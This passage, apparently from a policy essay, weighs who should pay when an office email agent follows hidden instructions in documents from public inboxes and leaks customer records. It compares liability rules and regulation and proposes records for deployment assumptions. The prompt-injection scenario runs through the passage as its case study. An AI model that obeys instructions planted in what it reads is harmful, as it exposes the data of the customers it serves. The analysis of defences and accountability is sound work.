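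*Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing fault through AI systems, explains how a court might weigh the evidence. If a developer's logs or risk assessments showed a danger, the court would treat the developer as having known about it. A user who exploited a known weakness could be negligent or worse. A user who deliberately bypassed strong, reasonable safeguards could relieve the developer of liability, but only if the misuse was not reasonably foreseeable.

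Companies partly choose how much they control and know. A developer that keeps no logs can't learn that its customers are connecting public inboxes. One that publishes its weights gives up control, and Ramakrishnan notes that victims will then find it harder to prove which model an attacker used. A rule based only on actual knowledge and present control would reward both choices. The law can reduce this problem by also basing responsibility on what a company should have known and whether giving up control was reasonable.

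That makes the answer fairer but less predictable. The developer and the broker might each spend years and a lot of money arguing about what the other should have known, while the customers wait for the outcome.

### Should a public body set the conditions?

Before anyone is harmed, a regulator could settle the main question by requiring every agent that can open customer records to withstand hidden instructions, regardless of any conditions in the manual about trusted documents. The developer would then know what to build and the broker what it was buying, and neither could pick a convenient threat model.

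The case for this is strongest when the possible harm exceeds the developer's assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of $5 billion whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. The developer can choose one of three safety programmes or none, and it can lose no more than its $5 billion however large the disaster. The last two columns of the table show the average cost of each choice under strict liability, first to the developer and then to society.

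| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Average cost to the developer | Average cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, but a developer that cares only about money chooses the basic one. Ramakrishnan uses the example to show that negligence law gives better incentives than strict liability here, because a careful developer may owe nothing. If courts treated the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer could escape liability by spending $50 million, which is less than the $60 million average cost of the basic programme. But if courts demanded the comprehensive programme, complying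 would cost $200 million, and the developer would do better to stay with the basic one and risk bankruptcy. So negligence law can still fail to produce the best result, whereas a regulator could require the comprehensive programme.

In an economic model by Chen, liability can work efficiently for ordinary losses, but regulation can do better against extreme risks. Companies can also run out of money well before a catastrophe. Character.AI, which faced several lawsuits over harm to teenagers, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026).

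Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to ensure that developers investigate and reduce the risks of their models. Illinois took a smaller step in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks explaining how they comply with industry safety standards, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). Because this is a duty to disclose, developers still mostly choose their own conditions.

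A regulator can also choose badly. It may depend on developers for information, as the FAA depended on Boeing, or set the assumed threat to suit the industry's budget, as critics said of the design basis threat for nuclear plants. Rules for AI would have to keep up with a technology that changes every few months. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas argues that AI's norms are too new for existing tort law to govern it. Weil (2025) disputes this in *The Case for AI Liability*. If Frazier is right, the norms may also be too new for a regulator to write into rules.

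It is also unclear how a regulator would answer for a bad rule. The FAA paid nothing for the assumptions it had permitted. If a regulator approved the trusted-documents condition and its approval protected the developer from lawsuits, customers might have nobody to claim compensation from. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, warns against giving companies blanket immunity in exchange for certification. A public rule could instead set a minimum, so that breaking it proves fault but a company that meets it can still be found at fault. The regulator could answer for its rules by publishing its reasons, reviewing each rule on a fixed date, and contributing to a compensation fund when a rule it refused to change leads to harm.

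### What would each rule encourage?

If stating an assumption removed liability, a developer would gain by assuming more. Suppose 100 firms connect the agent to public email, and each has a 1% chance a year of a $500,000 leak. The total expected loss is $500,000 a year, and the developer could prevent most of it with the $200,000 check. But if a sentence in the manual shifted liability for the leaks to someone else, the developer would save money by writing the sentence and skipping the check. It could also assume careful staff, honest customers and perfectly configured databases without making the agent any safer.

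The RISE Act limits this by excluding recklessness and requiring updates. But the 30-day deadline for reporting a new failure starts only when the developer discovers it, so a developer can avoid the deadline by not looking for failures. The evidence that companies already behave this way is weak. The Future of Life Institute alleges that frontier developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms, but it is campaigning for a law against such contracts and gives no figures.

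If stating an assumption never reduced liability, developers might withhold useful systems. Vaccines offer some evidence of this. Ramakrishnan quotes research which found that after Congress shielded American manufacturers from lawsuits, vaccine research flourished and several new vaccines reached the market. But Congress also created a public programme to compensate injured people, so the example supports replacing lawsuits with another way to compensate people more than it supports removing them.

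Developers might also stop writing assumptions down, since a record can help a victim prove that the developer knew about a danger. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports something similar in cyber insurance, where companies suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Ramakrishnan describes the same pattern in lawsuits over toxic substances. Strict liability wouldn't solve the problem, because evidence that a company knew about a risk can still lead to punitive damages.

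Records can also protect the company that keeps them. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses case studies from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that documentation reduces liability for responsible developers. In the Raine case, OpenAI cited its published safety results as part of its defense. But a careless developer may still gain from having no records, which is a reason to make them compulsory.

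Changing who is liable may also have less effect than legislators expect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company supplying an AI model to other firms. Making the supplier liable can raise or lower total investment in safety, depending on how the costs of accidents work. In one case, the only effect is that the supplier raises its fees to recover the cost. The Future of Life Institute's proposed ban on contracts that shift liability wouldn't obviously prevent this, since a higher fee isn't a promise to cover anyone's losses.

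These incentives support a rule between the two extremes. A stated assumption could reduce the developer's liability if it was reasonable to believe, if the developer kept checking it, and if it reached someone who could act on it. It would affect only how the developer and the broker split the compensation owed to the broker's customers.

### Changing the facts of the leak

The four answers differ most on the original case, in which the developer stated its condition and nothing suggested that anyone would break it. Three changes to the facts reduce these differences.

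| Answer | Original case | The developer advertised the agent for email | The broker ignored a clear warning about public email | The developer had earlier reports of this attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment as it is | Developer | Developer | Developer, which might recover part from the broker | Developer |
| Disclosed conditions | Broker | Developer, because the advertisement contradicts the condition | Broker | Broker, unless the developer failed to pass the reports on |
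| Control and knowledge | Both | Mainly the developer | Mainly the broker | Mainly the developer, if the broker didn't know |
| Public conditions | Whoever broke the public rule | Developer, if the rule requires tests for advertised uses | Broker, if the rule makes deployers heed such warnings | Developer, if it had to report attacks; the regulator too, if it ignored them |

The advertisement is the easiest change to judge, because a developer can't invite customers to connect their email and then rely on a manual that tells them not to. Even someone who thinks disclosure should limit liability has to consider the advertisement as well as the manual.

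The warning is harder to judge because its value depends on how it reached the broker. A sentence on page 40 of a manual counts for less than a message that names the danger and asks for confirmation when someone tries to connect a public inbox. If the broker's manager read such a message and clicked through it, the broker deserves much of the blame. But in that case the developer's software could evidently detect that the inbox was public, so the developer could have blocked the connection until the broker switched on the human check.

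Earlier reports matter because they show the developer that its assumption is false. One report from a customer with an unusual setup might justify only an investigation, but ten from ordinary firms would mean that the developer was selling an office agent whose safety argument depended on a condition that offices don't meet.

Both companies can also be at fault. If the developer had ten reports and the broker ignored a clear warning, neither can use the other's conduct to excuse its own. A court might divide the $500,000 equally between them, but the customers should still be able to collect all of it from whichever company can pay.

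### A record for each assumption

Each of these judgements depends on evidence about who knew what and when. Chan's *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* reaches a similar conclusion by modelling AI systems that act as doctors. If logs, warnings and prescriptions show whether the AI, the patient or the disease caused the harm, holding the AI's side liable for its faults works as accident law intends. If the records are too coarse to show this, a different rule may be best.

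A developer could keep a short record for each deployment assumption. The one for the email agent might look like this:

| Entry | For the email agent | Existing practice or proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Every document the agent reads comes from a trusted source | Suppliers of car parts already write such assumptions down for carmakers |
| Owner | A named manager at the developer, and another at each firm that uses the agent | British military aviation already has named duty holders; for AI this is a proposal |
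| Evidence | A monthly count of what customers have connected, and tests with hostile documents | Safety cases already cite evidence for their claims; requiring it for every assumption is a proposal |
| Monitoring signal | The number of firms using public inboxes, and reports of hidden instructions | The car industry already watches for new problems on the road, and AI developers watch for some kinds of misuse |
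| Action if it fails | At the fourteenth firm or the first confirmed attack, switch on the human check within two days, warn every customer and reopen the safety argument | Aviation regulators already order changes or ground aircraft; fixed triggers for AI assumptions are a proposal |

The assumption's owner needs the authority to carry out the record's last entry. A manager who can count public inboxes but has to ask the sales department before changing the agent lacks that authority. The broker's manager needs less, mainly a copy of the record and the ability to disconnect the inbox.

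Most of the individual entries have a precedent in some industry, but combining them into one record that the developer shares with its customers is a proposal, as is giving that record legal effect. A legislature could require developers to keep such records and let courts treat a missing one as evidence of carelessness. It could also say that recording a doubt about an assumption is not by itself an admission of fault, so that an engineer who suspects customers are connecting public inboxes has no reason to leave that suspicion out. Ignoring the doubt afterwards would still count against the company.
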